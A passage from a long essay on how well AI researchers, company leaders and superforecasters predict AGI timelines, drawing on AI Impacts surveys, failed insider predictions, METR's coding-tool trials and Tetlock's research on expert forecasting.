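Neuroscientists looked somewhat better. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), language models again beat the specialists, but the specialists were more likely to be right when they felt confident. Their confidence was more informative than Kahneman and Klein would have led one to expect. The task was easier, though. Participants had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results, and Wen and colleagues point out that even a small trained model can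 do that more than 80% of the time.

A critic of superforecasters could fairly object that AGI doesn't depend on any one idea. A researcher may be unable to tell which of two methods is better and still know that the field tries thousands of methods each year and that enough will work to keep progress going. Totals are often easier to predict than their parts, as they are in insurance. But forecasting overall progress means estimating a growth rate, which Cotra got wrong.

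### How researchers' dates move with the question

The best-known evidence on when researchers expect AGI is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has also asked when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

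*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the newest edition of AI Impacts' survey of researchers, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and 2,052 replied, but it then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The remaining respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, and compares it with the 2022 edition.

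| Edition | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although the definitions and how the questions were asked probably contribute. The gap is several times the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to framing.

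The way analysts combine the answers also matters, because AI researchers can be cited in support of very different dates. Answers to the 2023 question about tasks give even odds by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and the median expert then gives only a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 a chance of 1% or less.

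Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. She may well be right, but better methods wouldn't make the respondents' opinions more stable. People who know when AGI is coming should not give answers half a century apart to two questions with nearly the same meaning.

### How researchers' dates move between editions

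The median date has also moved much closer. Portfolio gives 2061 for the first edition, in 2016, which was 45 years away at the time. The latest edition's median was 2042, only 18 years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, and the wording can't explain it, because the questions in those two editions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

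Large revisions can be reasonable. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two editions, and researchers who ignored them would have been worse forecasters. But people who use evidence well should move their predicted dates later about as often as earlier. All three changes in this series moved the dates earlier, which suggests that the researchers repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. However, there were only three changes, and chance alone would make all of them earlier one time in eight.

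An older survey does not fit this pattern neatly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. That is close to the latest date from AI Impacts, but more than a decade earlier than its 2016 date. The older survey used different respondents and a different definition, so expert opinion may not have actually shifted later and then earlier again. If the early group turns out to be right, it will have made its forecast before any of the advances that persuaded later researchers.

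The 2024 answers are almost two years old, and they probably leave out many of the people closest to the technology, because the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Those people might give earlier dates, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

Researchers will get feedback much sooner on some of the surveys' other questions. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Judging by METR's time horizons, AI may well be able to do both already.

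### Knowledge that needs no practice

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Researchers could reply that they don't need intuition to predict when AGI will arrive. An astronomer can calculate the path of a newly discovered comet because the theory behind the calculation has passed thousands of tests on other objects. Similarly, someone who understands why more compute reduces a model's error might be able to work out where AI is heading without any practice at predicting when AGI will arrive.

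Forecasting from causal knowledge clearly works at short range, as Steinhardt's MMLU estimate showed. But the astronomer has a tested theory for every step of the calculation, whereas scaling laws predict only a model's error, not the point at which it will amount to AGI. To estimate that point, researchers have to rely on judgement without feedback, as Cotra did when she used biological comparisons that nobody could check.

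The survey answers also suggest that most researchers don't calculate their dates from an explicit model of AI progress. If they did, they would notice that doing every task includes doing every job, and their dates for the two would be close together.

Superforecasters meet the feedback condition no better than machine learning researchers do on this question. The IARPA tournament gave them a kind learning environment, with regular scores on short-range political questions. But in the terms of Hogarth and colleagues, they learned in one setting and are now predicting in another. After the XPT, their AGI forecasts also changed with the wording of the question.

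When cues are weak, simple statistical rules usually do at least as well as experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared the two. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test results, then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. The formulas were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer whenever the test results are the same.

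This fits the XPT, in which individual superforecasters and experts both failed to beat a trend line. But Kahneman and Klein add that such a rule needs a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Forecasters have past cases for compute, spending and benchmark scores, but none for AGI. They can therefore use a rule to extend the trend in any of these quantities, but not to work out what level would be enough for AGI.

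## How closeness to the technology can produce overconfidence

Lack of feedback can explain why machine learning researchers' AGI dates are unreliable, but not why those dates would be too early. Defenders of superforecasters make the stronger claim that working on AI leads people to expect too much of it. This could happen in several ways, and each would produce somewhat different errors.

The claim also conflates bias with overconfidence. A forecaster is biased if their dates are too early on average, and overconfident if their ranges are too narrow. Suppose a researcher gives 90% ranges for the dates of 100 events. About ten events should fall outside the ranges. If 40 do, half of them early and half late, the researcher is overconfident but not biased. If nearly all 40 come late, the researcher is also biased towards early dates and needs to move the ranges as well as widen them. Tetlock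 found overconfidence among political experts, who had given probabilities he could score. Most public predictions about AI give a single date with no range, so they can show that a forecaster's date was too early but rarely that the forecaster was overconfident.

### Five possible causes

The simplest cause is self-selection. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. The company's employees would then predict early dates for AGI even if their work had not misled them. If self-selection is the only cause, they predicted early dates before they joined, and equally skilled researchers elsewhere predict later ones.

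Another cause is the inside view, the psychologists' term for planning from the details of a task. The planner lists the steps to the goal, estimates how long each will take, and leaves out obstacles that nobody has met yet. The outside view is estimating from how long similar projects took. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) note in *How We're Predicting AI* that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved. The inside view should therefore lead insiders to predict dates that are too early, especially for anything that depends on laws, budgets or habits outside the laboratory.

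Money and reputation could have a similar effect. Predicting an early date attracts investors, recruits and attention, so people may give dates they don't believe. If these incentives matter, we would expect people to give earlier dates on stage than in anonymous surveys or paid forecasts, and to be slow to admit that a prediction was wrong.

Insiders also talk mostly to one another. In a small community with shared beliefs, forecast dates should cluster and move together, and agreement among ten colleagues would be little better evidence than one colleague's opinion.

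Finally, researchers see models' test scores every day but see customers much less often, so they may assume that a model that does well on tests will also do well in use. Their forecasts of adoption would then be poor even if they forecast benchmark scores well.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. He had to interpret phrases like "during this century" himself.

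Armstrong and Sotala found that about 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The researchers also found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

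Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column they used recorded how a prediction was justified, not who made it. A prediction counted as "expert" if it relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

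Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual field. The table shows how many in each group put AI at two distances.

| | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and other AI researchers both have technical training, but those who chose to work on AGI expected it sooner and gave dates much like the futurists'. Self-selection would produce this pattern. However, Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, and nobody knows what these people believed before they chose their field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names self-selection as one of only two plausible sources of substantial bias towards early dates. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, which would distort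 any database of such predictions.

The database doesn't show which group was right. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest, and suspected that the newer ones shared the same faults. But human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed by then had failed. A prediction made in 2010 that AI was 20 years away can't be judged until 2030.

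They also distinguish progress that comes from hard work and money, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which people forecast poorly. A forecaster who derives a date for AI from the growth of computing power assumes that no new idea is needed. Many of the predictions in the database depend on this assumption, which the forecasters didn't defend.

### Predictions that have come due

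The next table lists forecasts by people who built the technology or ran companies that did. Each forecast is well known or appears in a published collection, and the date it gave has passed or nearly passed. Forecasts become well known for being bold, and often for failing, so the table can't be used to estimate how often insiders are wrong.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950: a computer passes for human with 30% of judges | about 2000 | Not by then |
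| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Not yet |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Demand for radiologists has grown |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself across the United States | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024: AI is probably smarter than any single person | 2025 | Missed on most readings |
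| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half at his own company a month later |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025: AI can work alone for a full eight-hour day | mid-2026 | Met at a 50% success rate, not at 80% |

The early pioneers were only just founding the field, so they had no companies to promote and no community of AI researchers to conform to. The inside view explains their errors better. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, predicted that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* examines this and four other cases, and concludes that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. The five cases were chosen because they were famous, so they may not be representative.

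Self-driving cars show how hard it can be to grade an insider's forecast. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was determined to make sure he wouldn't need one. That was as much a goal as a forecast. In 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened rides without a human driver to the public in Phoenix. The engineering was about a year late, but teenagers almost everywhere else still needed a licence.

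### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's systems. At a conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. According to Inside Story, an Australian magazine, he added that it might take ten.

Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

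Hinton was forecasting what AI could do, but his advice about training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would replace them once it could. Even a program that reads scans better than a radiologist doesn't do the rest of the job. In the United States, hospitals usually can't charge extra for using AI, and some malpractice insurers won't cover its mistakes. An ageing population also needs more scans. The inside view leaves out obstacles like these, which someone who had run a hospital department would probably have thought of.

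The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, and that neither objected. They may have agreed with him, or they may just have been polite. Gans himself found Hinton's reasoning compelling at the time, so an outsider to computer science could make the same mistake.

### Amodei and the share of code

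In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve months. The transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), shows that he acknowledged the remaining obstacles. Programmers would still have to decide what to build, how to design it and whether it was secure.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, graded the forecast seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It charitably took the claim to be about Anthropic alone and counted only code that programmers had merged into a shared codebase. It estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI was writing about half of this code, and 90% on only a minority of teams. Redwood expected the company as a whole to need 9 to 15 months to reach 90%.

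Later figures don't settle the matter. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). But in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of its merged code in May, fourteen months after the forecast. The two figures probably measure different things. For programmers in general, the forecast was much further off. Early in 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the changes submitted to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other AI tools would add to that, but hardly enough to reach 90%.

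Amodei's later comments are better evidence of incentives than the forecast itself. In an interview that autumn he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed he said that it held for many teams, not uniformly. Redwood worries more about these comments than about the missed date, because Anthropic benefits if progress looks fast. Amodei may also have had only a vague idea of the number. Either way, the head of the company was an unreliable source on a figure his own staff could have counted.

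If reaching 90% took about twelve months, the middle of Redwood's range, then it took 2.7 times as long as the middle of Amodei's range. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable trends has also been slower, at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a detailed scenario partly written by former insiders. At that pace, everything takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted.

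Errors of this size would matter in the XPT. Counting from 2022, the experts' date for advanced AI was 24 years away and the superforecasters' was 38, or 1.6 times as far. But the same correction would close much less of the gap between today's company leaders and the superforecasters. If someone expects AGI in three years and it takes 2.7 times as long, it arrives in about eight, which is still decades earlier than many superforecasters expected. An error measured over months also may not be proportionally as large over decades.

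### Do insiders think alike?

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, quotes several company leaders who gave similar dates for AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought it would probably come before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said three to five years.

Three people who had left OpenAI gave later dates. Andrej Karpathy said about a decade, Ilya Sutskever five to twenty years and Daniel Kokotajlo five to ten. Shared beliefs or incentives could explain the difference, although Sutskever now runs his own AI company. Self-selection could also explain it, because people who doubt a company's dates may be more willing to leave. Comparing six people who defined the goal in different ways isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

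AI experts outside the leadership of these companies disagree widely. Their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive moved further apart during the XPT, and the experts Armstrong and Sotala studied often differed by fifty years. Shared beliefs are therefore a reason to discount agreement within a laboratory, but not to discount the views of AI researchers as a group. Many of those researchers have underestimated progress. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier with each new survey, and Steinhardt, a specialist, expected less progress on the MATH benchmark than Hypermind's generalists did.

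### Forecasts that were right or too cautious

*2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025, not all by insiders. Nine overestimated AI, one underestimated it, and one was partly right. The only fully correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, who doubted that any single system would do more than four of the hard tasks on a list. The collection is a convenience sample, and its author points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

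Some insiders have forecast well. Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, expected models to work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. METR's 50% time horizon had already passed eight hours by February, but the 80% horizon was still far below eight hours in May, so whether he was right depends on how reliable the models have to be.

Amodei's most important forecast also held up. He says that around 2019, when the models he was studying cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, he and his colleagues predicted that improvement would continue up to $10 billion, and that within about five years AI would help people program and earn billions of dollars. This is his own account, and people remember their successes more readily than their failures. But he left OpenAI to found a company based on this belief, which many people inside and outside OpenAI rejected at the time. His current forecast is also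 less certain than critics tend to suggest. In the same talk, he gave a 70% or 80% chance that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and said that progress might stop within months. Musk, by contrast, said in 2025 that superintelligence would arrive that year or "next year for sure", which is overconfident in a way that Amodei's forecast isn't, even if both men turn out to be too early.

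Self-selected believers in rapid AI progress can also make accurate one-year forecasts. Most participants in the AI Digest survey for 2025 came from social media and a newsletter. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Yet their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the results.

The same survey fits poorly with the idea that enthusiasts mistake success on tests for success in use. That mistake would lead them to overestimate adoption, but these forecasters expected AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did. Epoch AI considered whether outdated revenue figures in the survey had misled them. With up-to-date figures and the growth rates many participants assumed, they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion, compared with actual revenue of $30.4 billion. One participant, who writes Planned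 Obsolescence, also forecast far too little revenue, even though her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high. However, participants did overestimate public attention. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### METR's trial of coding tools

Forecasts by company leaders are hard to compare because each concerns something different. In 2025 METR asked several groups to predict the same number. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

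The forecasters included 54 machine learning experts, some from leading AI companies, and 34 economists. METR gave them details of the study and paid them up to $50 or $100 for accurate forecasts. The programmers also made forecasts and gave another estimate when they finished.

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
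| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (forecast and actual times had correlations of about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after using it for months.

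Knowledge of machine learning gave no advantage here, but the trial doesn't show that closeness to AI caused the error, because the economists were just as far off. Incentives are also a poor explanation, since METR paid the experts for accuracy. The most natural explanation is that the experts relied on results from artificial tasks. Two earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on such tasks, and the experts' average forecast was almost exactly halfway between. The programmers in METR's trial, by contrast, worked on large, complicated projects that they knew extremely well, and AI often lacked unwritten information about those projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

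The trial also can't be used to tell whether the experts were overconfident, because METR asked them for a single number rather than a range. It didn't include superforecasters, who might have made the same mistake.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out no effect. The real saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them unaided. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep them.

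*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, reports that METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about 6%. The reanalysis reaches 20% to 25% only with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The experts of 2025 may therefore have been early rather than simply wrong, but no trial has yet confirmed a time saving as large as they forecast.

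People still report much bigger gains than anyone has measured. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. If so, people can work closely with the technology without overrating it, provided they have seen their past errors.

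### Advance knowledge of unreleased models

Insiders can reply that they give early dates because they have seen models that outsiders haven't. This advantage is real but short-lived. GPT-4 existed about seven months before its release in March 2023, and Amodei says Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six. These are only two cases, and the delay varies.

Six months of advance knowledge can matter a great deal in a forecast for next year. If time horizons double every four months, the length of the longest tasks AI can do grows 2.8-fold in six months, and an insider might already know the answer to a benchmark question. Advance knowledge matters much less when forecasting a date decades away. An unreleased model that is on trend gives no reason to change the date, but one that is a doubling ahead brings it forward by one doubling time, which is four months on the faster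 trend and seven on the slower.

The advantage is greater if the new model shows that the trend itself has changed. Suppose AGI is ten doublings away. If insiders learn that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, their forecast moves from 70 months away to 40, two and a half years earlier. But outsiders can make the same correction when the model comes out, so a disagreement that lasts for years must have some other cause.

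Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it, which implies that the company that built it doesn't fully know either. Insiders' knowledge of spending plans may be more useful than an early look at a model, because data centres take years to build and superforecasters' worst input errors were about spending. That knowledge would improve a forecast of compute several years ahead, but not an estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

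## Generalists against specialists in other fields

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but researchers have compared generalists with specialists in politics, health and social science, where the outcomes are known. The results favour neither side as clearly as people who argue about AI tend to assume. Much of the evidence people cite for generalists comes from studies that either didn't test superforecasters or didn't test them separately.

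### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* did more than any other work to make people doubt political experts. According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, it describes forecasts by about 280 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The project ran for almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait to learn the outcomes. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep it or gain it at the next election. Points of 6, 3 and 1 were in effect probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

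Tetlock scored two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. A person is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A person discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who always predicts an event's long-run frequency has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

The specialists forecast little better in their own fields than people from other fields did. They also struggled to beat simple rules, such as assuming that governments will change as often as they have in the past, and a formal statistical model beat all of them. In *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts "disconcertingly quickly". Tetlock saw no reason to think that contributors to top journals read a developing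 situation better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

The outsiders in Tetlock's main comparison, whom he called dilettantes, were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their own area. He defines the term only in his last appendix, where Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research looked it up for their review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Undergraduates did far worse than the dilettantes or the specialists. The closest equivalent to a dilettante in AI may be a computer scientist from another branch of the subject, rather than a superforecaster who follows the news.

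The study also came too early to test superforecasters. Most of its forecasts had resolved by 2003, eight years before IARPA's tournament began, and Tetlock had not selected anyone for accuracy. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) complains that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did, and denies that the book showed the experts to be no better than chimps throwing darts.

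The best-known result in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* is about how experts think rather than how much they know. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them between two types, hedgehogs and foxes, which he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea and trust it, especially over the long term. Foxes combine many small pieces of knowledge and distrust grand theories. According to LeCompte's review of the book, foxes forecast better, while hedgehogs predicted too much change.

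Some people who expect more compute to produce AGI may well be hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea, but a superforecaster who answers every question about AI by pointing to earlier hype does the same. Kokotajlo notes that Tetlock thinks hedgehogs are useful because they think deeply and produce detailed causal theories, which foxes can then weigh against one another. In AI, a fox would still need to know enough about the theories to judge them.

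### Where the 30% claim comes from

The well-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% goes back to a *Washington Post* column of November 2013. In it, David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepted communications. Writers later supported the claim with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament, and three colleagues. Ignatius can't have relied on that paper's full results, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared.

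Goldstein and his colleagues compared forecasts by intelligence analysts and the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal site where intelligence employees bet on events. Their market had an average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, of about 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts had a score of about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower.

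That method, called "all surveys logit", drew on a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It took their latest forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then extremized the combined forecast, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. A common formula for this is

p* = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

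where p is the combined probability and a is a number above 1 that the analyst fits to past questions. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.05, and if it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.43. This pays off when each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, because an average of their forecasts is then too timid. The gain comes from arithmetic, and no forecaster has to know anything more.

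Two further results from the same data suggest that the method of combining forecasts explains much of the gap. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters was notably less accurate. Goldstein's team had also picked "all surveys logit" after comparing about twenty methods, which biases the comparison in its favour, although the team replied that several others came within 2% of it.

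Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment Inc., confirmed in 2022 that the study had no separate pool of superforecasters. They admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. Even a 2017 paper by members of the project had described the result as superforecasters beating analysts.

They also made a reasonable case that superforecasters would have won. The following year, the project gave superforecasters their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of "all surveys logit". If the same had been true a year earlier, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by roughly a third, and the method of combining forecasts could not explain the difference. But this compares different questions in different years. The project had also picked its superforecasters from thousands of volunteers for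 their accuracy, while nobody had picked the analysts that way, so a fairer comparison would have been with the most accurate 2% of the analysts.

The analysts may not have been forecasting within their specialties. Anyone on their market could choose any question, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, adds that the traders were a small, self-selected part of the intelligence workforce, and perhaps the part best at forecasting.

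Analysts work as specialists when they write reports, but those reports seldom give numerical probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked readers to estimate the probabilities that 41 reports implied, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel found that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. The study may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

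Specialists appear to forecast well when their reports use words such as "likely" consistently. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted 2,013 such forecasts by intelligence analysts into numbers and found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts were underconfident, unlike many of the experts in Tetlock's book. Nobody asked generalists the same questions, so the result can't show which group would have forecast better.

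### Health, the pandemic and social science

After reviewing every study they could find, Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They did not conclude that skilled forecasters beat experts. Few studies had compared the two groups, and in most of those the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

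In the best study the review found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. It was the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. If the professionals' Brier score had been 0.200, the forecasters' would have been 0.194, a difference that could easily disappear with another set of questions. The study was an unpublished extension of a project on infectious diseases by Tara Kirk Sell and colleagues, in which 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. The XPT, which began a few months after the review came out, also found the two groups almost equally accurate across its resolved questions.

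Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. objected that most of the studies in the review included no superforecasters. He is right, and his objection also applies to people who cite such studies in favour of superforecasters. He also said that forecasters and experts do best when they work together. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' dates for AGI.

Specialists did better against the public in forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020, participants predicted four quantities for the end of the year, with ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate even than the quarter of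 the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, so being good with numbers did not make up for knowing less about epidemics.

But the experts still greatly underestimated the pandemic. Their ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four answers, while a well-calibrated person's would have contained three. Something similar happened with the XPT's AI benchmarks, where both groups' central forecasts were too low, though the specialists' were less so. The survey included no trained forecasters, who might have given wider ranges.

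Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope gave social scientists a task much closer to their daily work. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), they paid thousands of online workers to alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes, and varied the incentives, such as more money or a donation to charity. They then asked 208 academics to predict how much effort the workers would put in under 15 of the incentive schemes.

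The academics as a group came closer to the actual numbers than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the schemes from least to most effective. Among the academics, rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments were unrelated to accuracy. The average of their forecasts beat 96% of the individual academics. DellaVigna and Pope could also use measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to pick out the better forecasters among the non-experts. They called these forecasters superforecasters, though they held no formal title.

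If machine learning resembles this case, researchers would forecast better than newcomers, but the most famous researchers would forecast no better than their colleagues. That would matter for the AI debate, where the views of a few celebrated scientists get most of the attention.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

All these forecasts concerned the near future, but a very small part of Tetlock's project looked much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 he asked professionals how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

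Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they said they had worked on the subject professionally. Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The others were also professionals, forecasting outside their speciality. Most participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions.

The specialists were clearly more accurate on nuclear weapons. Their Brier scores averaged 0.034 and the others' 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the IARPA tournament's scale ran from 0 to 2). On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, not a significant difference. Tetlock and colleagues published the forecasts by country in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a 2024 reply to commentators. The table shows average probabilities over 25 years.

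| | Nuclear specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Twelve other places | 4% | 8% | No |

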